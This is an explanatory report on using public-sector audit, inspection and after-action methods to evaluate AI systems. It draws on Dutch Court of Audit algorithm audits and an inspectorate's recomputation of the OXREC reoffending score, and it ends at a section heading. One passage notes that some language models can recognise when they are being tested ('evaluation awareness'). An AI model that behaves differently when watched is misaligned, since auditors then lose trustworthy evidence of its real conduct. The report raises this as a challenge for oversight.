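# Using public-sector audit and inspection methods to evaluate AI systems before and after deployment

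## How audits, inspections and after-action reviews establish facts

A public-sector audit is an independent examination of whether a government body's accounts, conduct or results meet a stated standard. Most countries have a supreme audit institution, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Netherlands Court of Audit, that is independent of the ministries it examines. Inspectorates do related work on site in schools, prisons and care homes, and accident investigators do it after a crash. All of these bodies now encounter AI systems in their work, and companies, researchers and newer public bodies have borrowed their methods. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes AI auditing as a young field that lacks the standardised tools, metrics and expertise of auditing in finance or health care.

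How far the older methods can fill that gap depends on how they establish facts and on the assumptions they rest on about the thing being examined.

### The kinds of examination

Suppose an agency pays a monthly housing benefit to 40,000 households. Several kinds of examiner might look into the benefit, each with a different question.

The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) writes the standards that national auditors share, known as ISSAIs. Its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) distinguishes three main types of audit. For an agency that pays a housing benefit, a financial audit determines whether the accounts state spending on the benefit without material misstatement from fraud or error. A compliance audit determines whether the awards followed the governing rules, which may be statutes, budget resolutions or general principles of proper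 official conduct. A performance audit examines economy, efficiency and effectiveness, which here means whether the benefit keeps families housed, at what cost, and why it falls short where it does.

An inspector visits an agency's office and judges its work against legal or professional standards. Accident investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, come in only after serious harm and work mostly in fields such as transport. In an after-action review, an agency's own staff examine a single event in a structured way.

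| | Who orders it | Powers | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Statute, usually every year | Access to accounts, records and staff | An opinion on the accounts |
| Compliance audit | Statute, the legislature or the auditor | The same access; in some countries, judgment on officials' liability | An opinion, or findings against the rules |
| Performance audit | Usually the auditor, sometimes the legislature | The same access, seldom any power to compel change | Findings, causes and recommendations |
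| Inspection | The law behind the inspectorate, on a cycle or after a complaint | Entry to premises, often without notice; in some fields, fines or loss of a licence | A report or rating for one site or firm |
| Accident investigation | The law, once an accident has happened | Control of wreckage and recordings, compulsory testimony | An account of causes, with safety recommendations |
| After-action review | The organisation's own leaders | Their ordinary authority over staff | Agreed changes, each with a person responsible |

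Audit powers differ by country because they come from each auditor's legal mandate. Some supreme audit institutions are courts, whose judges can hold officials liable for misspent money. Others report their findings and make recommendations, and leave it to parliament to press the government to act.

Accident investigators give up the power to punish, partly so that people will speak candidly. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the model for air accident inquiries, makes prevention their sole objective and excludes blame and liability. Auditors reason similarly about witnesses. GAO's *Requirements*, the evidence chapter of the US government auditing standards, ranks testimony from people who can speak freely above testimony from people who may have been intimidated.

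Audits also differ in who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, the audited body measures itself and presents the result, such as a set of accounts. The auditor then gathers evidence on that result, and so depends on someone else's choice of what to report. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Financial audits are always attestation engagements, and performance audits are normally direct reporting engagements.

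### A compliance audit, step by step

The auditors of the housing benefit first agree with the agency on the subject, the scope, access to data, the kind of report and who is responsible for what. They decide that the audit will cover all awards paid in one calendar year and examine whether each amount was right. It will not cover refused applications.

Next, the auditors need audit criteria, the written standards they will use to judge their findings. Here the criterion is the benefit regulation, under which a household receives its monthly rent minus 30 per cent of any monthly income above €1,000. INTOSAI's *ISSAI 4000* (2019), the standard for compliance audits, lists nine qualities of suitable criteria. One is reliability, which means that another auditor applying the criteria in the same circumstances would reach a consistent conclusion. The benefit rule easily meets this requirement,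 but "awards should be fair" would not until someone restated it in terms an auditor can check.

The auditors assess the risks before they test anything. A caseworker might mistype an income, a claimant might hide a job, or a software update might change the percentage. The auditors find out which safeguards the agency has against each of these. They also set a materiality level, the point at which errors would be likely to influence the decisions of the report's readers, and choose 2 per cent of awards.

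The agency's main safeguard is a rule that staff must match every declared income against tax records before the first payment. In a test of controls, the auditors check that such a safeguard exists and operates. They pull 60 files, look for a record of the match, and repeat some of the matches themselves. Nine files contain no record of a match. The control exists but does not operate consistently, so the auditors cannot rely on it and must test more of the awards directly. US federal auditors have a separate manual for testing controls built into software. GAO reissued the 493-page manual in June 2026, Legis1 reported.

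Substantive tests check the results themselves. The auditors draw 200 awards at random, obtain pay slips and rent contracts, and recalculate each award. One household has a rent of €700 and an income of €1,500, so it should receive 700 − 0.3 × (1,500 − 1,000) = €550. The agency paid €580 because a caseworker had typed the income as €1,400. Ten of the 200 awards are wrong, or 5 per cent. With a sample of that size, the auditors can be 95 per cent confident that the true share lies between about 2.4 and 9 per cent, or between 960 and 3,600 households, and even the lower figure is above their threshold.

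INTOSAI considers substantive testing alone effective only in rare cases. The benefit audit shows why, since its sample gives only an error rate, which the missing tax matches help to explain.

GAO breaks a finding into four elements. The criterion is the regulation, the condition is that about one award in twenty does not comply with it, the cause is the uneven income check, and the effect is money that went to the wrong households or did not reach the right ones. An audit meant only to establish what is happening now can stop at the condition.

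The agency then reads the draft and responds, which can change the result. Suppose the agency proves that two of the ten errors were correct awards, because the households' incomes had changed and the auditors had used old pay slips. Eight errors in 200 give a range of about 1.7 to 7.7 per cent, which now includes the 2 per cent threshold. The auditors test 200 more awards and find ten more errors. With 18 errors in 400, the range is about 2.7 to 7 per cent. All of it is above the threshold, and the evidence for the finding is stronger than before. The final report includes the agency's replies and the auditors' assessment of them.

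The auditors then make recommendations, though INTOSAI warns them against going into so much detail that they take over management's role and lose their objectivity. They follow up, perhaps a year later, to check whether staff now match every income. If staff do not, a further report may go to parliament.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

INTOSAI requires audit evidence to be both sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is sufficient when there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. It is appropriate when it is relevant (it bears logically on the question), valid (it represents what it purports to represent) and reliable (the method behind it is transparent and reproducible). A large quantity of evidence does not make up for poor quality. For example, an auditor cannot find caseworkers' typing errors in ten thousand payment records that show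 only the incomes as typed, but can find them by checking forty of those records against pay slips.

Whether evidence is relevant depends on the kind of error an auditor is looking for. *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2015), the Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (AUASB) national version of the international standard on evidence, gives the example of unpaid bills. An auditor can find overstated bills by examining the recorded ones, but has to check other sources, such as suppliers' statements, to find bills that are missing. Similarly, in the benefit audit, a sample of payments of any size will omit families the agency wrongly refused, because they received no payment.

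Auditors rank evidence largely by how few steps separate them from the fact. GAO and the AUASB both rank evidence the auditor obtains directly, by computation or observation, above evidence obtained indirectly, and originals above copies. The AUASB also ranks documents above oral statements. When an auditor recalculates an award from a pay slip, errors can come only from the pay slip, the auditor's reading of the rule or the arithmetic, and a colleague can check all three. An auditor who relies on the case file must also trust whoever kept it. An auditor who interviews the caseworker must also allow for faulty memory and self-interest. Graduate School USA's *The Different Types of Evidence in Auditing and Legal Contexts*, a training text for government auditors, ranks testimony last for much the same reasons.

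This gives reperformance its high standing. The auditor carries out a calculation or procedure again, independently, and compares the result with the original. (INTOSAI's standard reserves the word for procedures and controls, and uses "re-calculation" for checks of arithmetic.)

The AUASB stresses that the ranking has exceptions. A correct recalculation from a forged pay slip still gives the wrong answer. Direct observation covers only the moment it takes place, and staff may check income more carefully when an auditor is in the room. Interviews are the quickest way to learn how an office works and where to look next, though INTOSAI considers them insufficient by themselves in most cases. Auditors therefore combine methods, and agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence than any single source.

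These rules are under revision. In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) proposed a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and stricter requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. It chose general principles over rules for particular technologies. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and the board aims to issue final standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its work plan (IAASB, 2026).

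### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance is how confident a reader can justifiably be in an auditor's conclusion. INTOSAI recognises two levels and holds that no audit can provide absolute assurance.

Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, and the auditor expresses it as a positive opinion that the awards comply with the regulation in all material respects. This normally requires most of the available techniques, including tests of controls and substantive tests. Limited assurance takes less work. The auditor might compare monthly spending with the number of households and average rents, inspect some documents, and conclude that nothing has come to light to suggest that the awards break the rules. A hurried reader can easily mistake this conclusion for a positive opinion, but it means only that a modest search found no problem.

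An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion has three alternatives. If the errors in the housing benefit are material but confined to one part of the scheme, the auditor gives a "qualified" opinion, which states that the awards comply except in that part. If material errors run through the whole scheme, the opinion is "adverse". If the agency had deleted its income records, the auditor might have to issue a disclaimer, which means giving no opinion because the evidence for one could not be obtained.

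### The after-action review

The after-action review comes from the US Army. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, a report from the Army's behavioural research institute, describes it as the method for giving units feedback on their performance in collective training. Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, counts the Army among the few organisations that have made such reflection standard procedure.

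In the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), the review has four parts, which amount to four questions:

1. What was supposed to happen?
2. What did happen?
3. What was right or wrong with what happened?
4. How should the task be done differently next time?

Another U.S. Army text, *After Action Reviews and Reports*, includes a separate question about the cause, "Why did it occur?" Users of the format outside the Army also commonly use the third question to ask why events differed from the plan.

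Suppose the housing agency pays 1,900 households twice one January. It had planned a single payment run, but the run stalled and a technician restarted it from the beginning. The restart procedure included no check for payments already made, so these households were paid again. The payments manager undertakes to add a check by March. This commitment matters most in practice because the Army guide requires the unit to identify who is responsible for each change.

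In an Army after-action review, a facilitator leads the discussion, and in small units everyone attends. The guide describes a squad leader who goes through a skirmish using only pinecones to represent the soldiers. Leaders are meant to avoid the tone of a critique, which gives a single viewpoint and discourages candour. An auditor would class much of this material as testimony from interested parties, which is weaker evidence. The Army partly compensates by collecting accounts from every level of the unit and having observers record events in order as they occur. The review is still not independent, because the participants review themselves, so it is more useful to an organisation that wants to improve than to an outsider who wants proof.

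### Four kinds of AI system

The housing agency could use software of very different kinds, and each would give an auditor a different object to examine.

A fixed formula is a set of rules and weights that people have written down, like the benefit calculation itself. Anyone with the formula and the inputs can work out the result by hand.

A machine-learning model gets its weights from past cases. An agency might train one on old claims to predict which new claims contain errors. The same inputs normally give the same score, but the pattern the model has learned may be hard to put into words.

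A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. It could answer claimants' questions in a chat window, but it may word its answer to the same question differently each time, or answer correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. Many agents are built around a language model. An agent in the benefit office might open a case file, query the tax database, correct an income figure and release a payment, each step depending on the result of the one before.

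### What auditors assume about the object

The procedures above work because a benefit scheme has certain properties that auditors seldom need to state. AI systems have these properties to varying degrees.

Findings about last year's awards are a guide to next year's only if the agency still works the same way. The AUASB lets auditors reuse evidence from an earlier audit only after they determine whether any changes affect its relevance. For a fixed formula, auditors can check this by comparing two versions. But a language model's supplier may replace it between testing and deployment, and the instructions, documents and tools around it can change even more often.

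**A sample represents the whole.** The auditors could generalise from 400 awards because they drew them at random from a complete list. Even if a sample of 200 awards contained no errors, up to 1.5 per cent of all awards could still be wrong, at 95 per cent confidence. Sampling may be unnecessary for a formula, since the AUASB mentions repetitive automatic calculations as a case for examining every item. A chatbot is harder to sample because nobody has a complete list of the questions people will ask it next year, so the auditor has to imagine what those questions might be and choose test questions on that basis.

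Auditors use records to establish what happened, but they know that documents can be forged. Electronic files may also be irretrievable after a time, so the AUASB suggests asking in advance that they be kept. AI developers, however, may never have created such records. Verma and colleagues list incomplete documentation and poor system logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI development. For an AI agent, the log of actions serves as the case file, and an auditor needs to know what produces the log and whether the agent could alter it. A language model's explanation of its own answer is closer to testimony than to a record.

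Audit standards allow for the fact that people may react to being audited. INTOSAI cautions that procedures that work well against error may fail against fraud, because fraud can involve organised concealment, and that an audit is normally not designed to detect fraud. Auditors and inspectors deal with such reactions through measures such as unannounced visits and written confirmation from third parties. They have never needed these measures for a formula that calculates awards, because it gives the same result whether or not anyone is watching. Some language models, however, can distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. This ability need not alter a model's behaviour, but an auditor who sees such a model behave well still has to find out whether the test itself caused the good behaviour.

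## The Netherlands Court of Audit checks government algorithms against a common standard

Before 2021, privacy law and security standards covered some of the risks of algorithms, but the Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for them, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Auditors could check a housing benefit against the benefit regulation, but they had no comparable text for the software that awards it. The Court wrote the requirements itself and used them to audit nine algorithms in 2022 and a police profiling system in 2026.

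### The framework and its questions

The Court drew up its framework during its first audit of algorithms, *Understanding Algorithms*, published in January 2021. Ministries and agencies submitted many dozens of algorithms at its request. Most were simple algorithms that send letters automatically or make a first selection of benefit applications. The auditors interviewed officials, studied documents and analysed three algorithms in detail. The Court found no fully self-learning algorithms, which it defined as those that carry out policy without human intervention, and concluded that the algorithms it audited were not black boxes.

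With advice from experts inside and outside government, the Court then listed risks and paired each with a question for the auditor. Four of these pairs, shortened here, illustrate the range.

| Theme | Risk | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Outside experts build the algorithm, leave, and take their knowledge with them | Has the organisation recorded agreements with the outside parties? |
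| Model and data | The law has changed since the developers built the model | Does the organisation regularly update the model to match current law? |
| Privacy | The organisation collects more personal data than it needs | Has it kept the data to a minimum? |
| IT controls | People without authorisation can get into the algorithm | Does the organisation change access rights as soon as someone leaves or changes jobs? |

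The governance theme has eight pairs, privacy has 15, and model and data has 24. Some of the model questions are quite technical, such as one about "target leakage", which occurs when developers train a model on information that won't be available when it makes predictions. Suppose an agency wants to predict which benefit claims contain errors, and its training files include the letters demanding repayment. The model will do very well on old claims, where a letter reveals the error, but badly on new claims, for which no letter exists yet.

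Ethics is the fifth perspective, but it has no questions of its own. The Court took four principles from European Commission texts (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability with transparency) and linked them to questions under the other perspectives. For example, it linked the questions about bias to fairness.

Some of the questions are more reliable audit criteria than others. Auditors can easily establish whether an organisation has carried out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of privacy risks that European law requires for some uses of data. Their judgement of whether it has "sufficient expertise" is much more open to dispute.

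GAO published its own framework five months after the Court, following a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profit organisations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has four principles (governance, data, performance and monitoring) and offers auditors both questions and procedures for each practice. The two frameworks overlap a good deal but differ in emphasis. Performance and monitoring are two of GAO's four principles, while the Dutch framework covers them in a handful of questions under governance and under model and data. The Dutch framework gives privacy and IT controls their own headings. GAO was also more worried about access. It warned that the inputs and operations of AI systems are not always visible, whereas the Dutch auditors had just found that they could follow the algorithms they examined.

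### How the Court chose and scored nine algorithms

The Court (in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer) describes the full method of its 2022 audit in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). The auditors began with the 2021 inventory and added cases from the national ombudsman, a research institute, the press and colleagues. They looked for algorithms that have a large effect on citizens or businesses and that seemed most likely to be handled carelessly. They chose only algorithms in current use and sought a range of policy fields and techniques.

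The Court chose the nine algorithms partly because it expected problems, so the six failures cannot be used to estimate the failure rate across the whole government, and the Court warned readers against doing so. The audit also covered only algorithms in current use, which excluded a notorious risk model that the tax authority's benefits department had used until July 2020 to select applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority had judged the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

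The Court asked the organisation to explain how it had limited each risk in the framework and to support the explanation with documents. The auditors also interviewed staff and noted what they observed during the interviews. At least two auditors made each assessment before the whole team discussed it and checked it for consistency with the others. The organisation then saw the result and could send a response and further documents, after which the auditors scored the controls again.

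The auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high risk by default, though the context or another safeguard could lower it. For example, if an agency cannot show who is able to edit a decision tree, the risk starts at high. The auditors might lower it to medium if a second official must approve every change before it takes effect and the agency can produce records of those approvals.

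Finally, the team gave the algorithm one overall verdict. A high remaining risk on a single important element was enough to fail it, so an agency could not make up for unprotected code with an excellent privacy policy.

Auditors would call nearly all of this a test of controls. The Court saw the models and found that it could explain them in outline, but its description of the method includes no recalculation of individual decisions. Most of the evidence came from the organisations it audited.

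### Three passes and six failures

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Technique | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps judge whether people are medically fit to drive | Decision tree | Met the framework |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Data exchange | Met the framework |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for checks on welfare payments | Data exchange | Met the framework |
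| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Sorts applications for COVID-19 business support by risk | Risk classification | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helps assess housing benefit applications | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
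| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Search function | Failed on several elements |
| National Office for Identity Data | Helps assess the quality of passport photographs | Image recognition | Failed on several elements |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Learning algorithm | Failed on several elements |

All three algorithms that passed are technically simple, and both complex ones failed. But four of the seven simple algorithms also failed, so simplicity does not ensure a pass.

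The Central Judicial Collection Agency is a good example of what the Court wanted. The agency depends on data from the vehicle registration authority to send speeding fines to the right person. It had a written agreement with the authority on service quality and regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions. The auditors could check both the agreement and the monitoring from documents, and both directly affect whether fines reach the right address.

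The most common failure was poor control over access, a general IT weakness that the Court had reported in government for years. Six of the nine organisations did not know whether access to the algorithm and its data was limited to staff who needed it, or who had the right to make changes. The Court added that organisations too often cited office-wide security measures, when an algorithm needs specific protection against someone altering it or manipulating its data.

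Much of an audit depends on access rights. In the housing benefit example from the previous section, an employee who changed 30 per cent to 35 in the code would alter thousands of awards at once. If the agency keeps no reliable record of changes, an auditor who reads the code today cannot tell which version calculated an award last March, so even a flawless review of the current version would establish very little about the year under audit.

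The Court also found agencies that processed data in bulk and took the absence of error messages as proof that nothing had gone wrong. Software can drop a person from a batch without producing an error message, so the framework includes a question about reconciling input with output. For example, if 40,000 households go in and 39,988 results come out, someone should investigate the 12 missing results.

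### The passport-photo algorithm

The National Office for Identity Data uses image recognition to help judge whether a photograph is good enough for an identity document. It had outsourced developing and managing the software, and its contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. As a result, the Office could not check whether the software still worked as intended.

The Office also did not know which features of a photograph the software took into account. The auditors checked all nine algorithms for variables, such as nationality, that could encourage discrimination, and this was the only one whose variables they could not see at all. The Court pointed out that the software might reject photographs of people of a certain nationality more often, and that neither the owner nor the auditors could rule this out. The Office had not carried out a data protection impact assessment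 either.

The Court calls this algorithm a "black box", but the contract made it opaque more than the technology did, since the supplier presumably knew which features its software measured. Even without the supplier's help or access to the code, the Office could have run a substantive test using the photographs and their outcomes. It could have drawn a random sample of submitted photographs, including rejected ones, and asked trained staff to judge them without seeing the software's decisions. Comparing the staff's judgments with those decisions would have given the rate of wrong rejections, both overall and separately for people with lighter and darker skin.

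The Court similarly advised the government to check for bias by comparing outcomes between groups, during design and again during use. Most of the nine organisations made no such comparison and did not routinely have the expertise to make one.

### The Crime Anticipation System

The police used a learning algorithm, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), to predict where and when the risk of incidents was high. CAS did not use nationality or a stand-in for it as a variable, so it was acceptable on that point. The Court was concerned about the historical data behind the predictions. If officers had watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others, the records would contain more crime from those areas, and the predictions could reproduce the difference.

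Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a year, but officers patrol the first more heavily and record 60 offences there and 30 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the first district as twice as risky. If commanders then move patrols there, the next year's figures might be 70 and 25, even though behaviour in the districts has not changed.

The usual test of a predictive model would miss this bias, because forecasts for the first district and the crimes officers later recorded there both depend on the same patrols and so would agree well. To find the bias, the police would need figures that do not depend on where officers go, such as surveys of victims or, for burglary, reports from residents. The Court found that the police did not check CAS for bias. It said it could not rule out such effects in some of the algorithms, but it did not find that CAS was biased.

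The police had also done no privacy impact analysis, and they had collected nationality data that they did not use in the calculations. The Court counted this as collecting more data than the purpose required. That is fair under the framework, but it is in tension with the demand for bias checks, since comparing outcomes by nationality requires knowing people's nationality. An organisation could probably satisfy both requirements by collecting nationality data for a sample, stating that it is for bias checks, and keeping it out of the model.

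Several of the audited organisations did not fully accept the findings. The Court replied that its requirements were not arbitrary and that the IT controls, for example, came from an international security standard and the Dutch government's own security baseline. The state secretary for digitisation, by contrast, took the findings seriously. She asked the responsible information and privacy officers to assess whether the six failing algorithms could stay in use during repairs, and was satisfied that they could. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. The police have since discontinued CAS, according to a headline of 27 February 2026 in NL Times' *RTI-G* listing.

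### iTrechter, the police profiling system

The Court now examines algorithms in its yearly audits of the ministries. In 2026, for example, it asked for improvements to the algorithm that Customs uses for export checks (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*). In the same round, it also examined a second police system, iTrechter (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)*, 2026).

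iTrechter analyses data from sensors, such as roadside cameras that read number plates. Police staff write profiles of behaviour that may point to a particular crime, and the software compares passing vehicles with them. A match is called a hit. The Court looked at how one unit, the Flexible Intervention Team, used the system on motorways. Officers on the team decide from experience which hits to follow up, and a hit alone does not entitle them to use police powers. They must observe other suspicious behaviour as well.

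The auditors checked 48 risks under governance, data and model, privacy, and IT controls. The police managed most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor must approve every profile before use, and no profile may run for longer than a year. The team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them, so corrections come quickly.

The results on discrimination were mixed. A profile discriminates directly if it selects people by a characteristic such as ethnicity. The auditors found that, for the profiles they examined, the police justified the chosen characteristics with objective information, which reduces this risk. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral criterion disadvantages one group much more than others. For example, a profile that selects vans crossing the border before dawn might catch many foreign seasonal workers on their way to a farm. The Court told the lower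 house of parliament, in written answers published in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination.

The team does adjust a profile when it notices that a group is producing unjustified hits. But these adjustments depend on officers noticing the problem, because the team does not record what its hits lead to. Nobody can establish how many hits officers follow up or how many of those stops are successful. Without these figures, the police cannot compare the success of stops between groups or show that the system helps to catch criminals. The police consider applications like iTrechter very valuable, but the auditors could neither confirm nor refute this.

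The police had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires for processing on this scale. In about half of the profiles the auditors examined, the police had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data they used, though every profile had a clear purpose. The standard form for a new profile had no question about whether the police were allowed to use the data for the profile's purpose.

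The Netherlands Court of Audit reported that the police could not properly show whether all the IT systems behind iTrechter were fully secure. Members of parliament asked whether the police had explained why they could not give access to this information. The Court answered that some of the software and underlying components are out of date, so the police cannot always demonstrate that they apply the usual security principles. It did not describe a refusal to give access. The police have intended to replace iTrechter for five years but have not managed to do so.

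A refusal by the police would have been more serious for their relationship with the auditor, but the evidence would be missing either way, so a reader still cannot tell whether the data are safe. The Court also did not examine the cameras, so it remains unclear how often they misread a number plate and produce a hit on the wrong car.

### Can a well-controlled algorithm still give bad results?

The framework offers only partial protection. An agency might restrict access, log every change and complete its privacy assessment, but still run a model that turns down people it should accept.

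The Netherlands Enterprise Agency used software to process applications for COVID-19 support. The software approved low-risk applications automatically, and applicants received the money within five days. It sent the rest to an official, and only an official could reject an application. The agency used its experience to improve later versions of the software, but it did not analyse the differences between applications and awards. The Netherlands Court of Audit noted that it was therefore unclear whether the agency had granted and refused the right applications. The auditors did not determine this themselves, and they still would not have known if the agency had put its IT controls in order.

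The Court can reasonably reply that the controls it expects include checks on outcomes. It asks whether the organisation monitors the model's output, uses performance measures and guards against bias, so an organisation that keeps good records but doesn't know its results should score badly on those points. The Court also defines a pass as meaning only that the organisation has taken measures to reduce the risks, not that the decisions are correct.

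This reply works well where an algorithm's owner tests its outcomes, because an auditor can then repeat some of the tests. In 2022 most of the owners had not tested for bias, so the auditors could report that the check was missing but not what it would have found. To find that out, auditors have to examine the results themselves, as when an inspectorate recomputes a reoffending score. For bias, they also have to decide which measure of fairness to use.

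Auditors can also find faults that no test of outputs would reveal, for example by asking who can open a file. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits service has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them identified by the algorithm. The algorithm might have done very well on an accuracy test, but in May 2025 the Court reported that staff who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes of their conversations with parents. Information that parents gave to get help could end up in a fraud inquiry. The service was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which relays reporting by the newspaper de Volkskrant.

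### Preparedness, registers and suppliers

Much public-sector audit work on AI examines the behaviour of models less directly than the Netherlands Court of Audit did in 2022. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), for instance, the Court asked 70 organisations which AI systems they used or had used. They listed 433, of which 167 were still experiments. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public Algorithm Register. The Court also noted that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

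A survey like this helps auditors decide what to examine, but it cannot show whether any of the 433 systems works. Because the organisations supplied the answers, it probably also misses systems that they did not recognise as AI.

Twelve European audit institutions, from Albania to Switzerland, concluded a parallel audit on a similar subject in March 2026. They examined how well governments had prepared for AI, including its legal, ethical and operational challenges, according to the State Comptroller of Israel (2026), whose office coordinated the work. Auditing preparedness lets auditors compare laws, strategies and responsibilities even where governments use quite different systems, and to do this before a harmful system is in operation. However, a country could do well in such an audit while still using an untested passport-photo algorithm.

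Registers and frameworks can also exist on paper with little effect in practice. The Algoritmekader is a government guide to the responsible use of algorithms, separate from the Court's framework. *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article on Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch municipalities, reports that the guide is often unknown to its intended users and too complex for them, that entries in the Algorithm Register are incomplete, and that purchased algorithms are overlooked.

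Purchased algorithms cause problems at every stage of an audit. The Court warned in 2021 that the government could become dependent on suppliers. A year later it found that the Directorate-General for Migration and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced their algorithms and could not tell whether anyone was managing the risks. When the auditors asked about suppliers' IT controls, organisations either provided no information or could not sufficiently show that the controls worked.

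Even a full set of documents would have left some doubt. A supplier has an interest in the sale, and the agency that passes the supplier's test report to the auditor may not be able to judge it. The report may also cover a different version of the product, or tests on photographs of people unlike those who apply for Dutch passports. An auditor can use the report to decide what to check, then repeat part of the test on the agency's own cases.

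The agency can do that only if it has the right to run such a test, which it should secure before the purchase. The Court therefore advised the government to record the objectives and the risk assessment when it buys or outsources an algorithm, and to monitor continuously whether the supplier keeps to the agreement. For the passport photographs, such a contract would have needed at least a list of the features the software measures, notice of each new version, and permission for the Office to run its own test set.

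## An inspectorate recomputes a reoffending score

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms but mostly tested the controls around them, leaving open whether individual results were right. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) has since checked the results of a single formula in full. For *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), or "Risky use of algorithms", it recomputed a score that the probation service uses to estimate whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime, and found that the software had never calculated the score correctly since the service introduced it in 2018.

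The score comes from OXREC, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. The three probation organisations in the Netherlands advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders. Their staff must complete OXREC for every advisory report, and they used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The software copies the result into the report, so it reaches the courtroom. The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention an OXREC estimate, always of general reoffending, meaning any new offence, violent or not.

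### The inputs and the formula

A probation officer enters thirteen facts about a person: sex, age, length of detention, whether the current offence is violent, any earlier violent conviction, marital status, education, employment, income, neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Each answer has a fixed number, called a model parameter, that raises or lowers a total. In the calculation for violent reoffending, for example, being a woman lowers the total by 1.364 and misusing drugs raises it by 0.4117.

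The software then converts the total into a probability. The formulas for the Netherlands are public, since Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, printed them in full. For general reoffending within two years they have this form:

risk = 1 − S^exp(c × T)

T is the person's total. S is the share of people with a total of zero who are expected to commit no new offences for two years, and c sets how strongly the total affects the result. Both constants depend on whether the person has been in detention.

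| | S | c | Risk when T is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 0.4450 | 0.8604 | 55.5% |
| Not detained | 0.5612 | 0.7741 | 43.9% |

The last column is easy to check by hand because exp(0) is 1, so the risk is 1 − S. For general reoffending, a risk below 30 per cent counts as low, 30 to 50 per cent as medium and anything higher as high. For violent reoffending, the limits are 10 and 30 per cent.

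### Three errors in the software

The Inspectorate worked on the case from January to October 2025. Its staff read the source code, the functional design (the document that sets out what the software should do), training material and the scientific studies behind the tool. They interviewed managers, privacy officers, IT staff and five probation officers, and requested figures on how the service used the tool. When they compared the code with the published formulas, they found three errors:

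1. The software had swapped the two formulas. People who had not been in detention got the formula for detained people, and the reverse.
2. It treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been detained.
3. In the calculation of general reoffending, the parameter for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The first two errors cancel out for one group. A man who spent three months in detention should get the formula for detained people. The software wrongly placed him among the non-detained, but because the two formulas were swapped, it still gave him the right one. An auditor who tested only people like him would have found nothing wrong with the choice of formula.

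The Inspectorate used the version history, code and design to establish that all three errors dated from 2018, which it could not have learned from recalculation alone.

Take a man who has not been in detention, misuses drugs, and has a total of exactly zero with the correct drug parameter, 0.571. His risk is 43.9 per cent, which is medium. With the wrong parameter, 0.512, his total drops to −0.059, and the formula gives 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × −0.059), or 42.4 per cent, which is 1.5 points lower but still medium. Under this formula the wrong parameter never lowers a score by more than about 1.7 points, so on its own it changes the category only for people just above a limit. For instance, a correct score of 51 per cent becomes 49.4, which turns a high risk into a medium one.

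Swapping the formulas changes the score far more. The software applied the formula for detained people to this man, with the wrong drug parameter in it, and produced a score of 53.7 per cent, which moved him from medium to high risk. Someone who had spent a year in detention, with the same total of zero and no drug problem, would have received about 44 per cent instead of 55.5. This comparison leaves aside that only the formula for detained people counts length of detention.

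### A model built on Swedish prisoners

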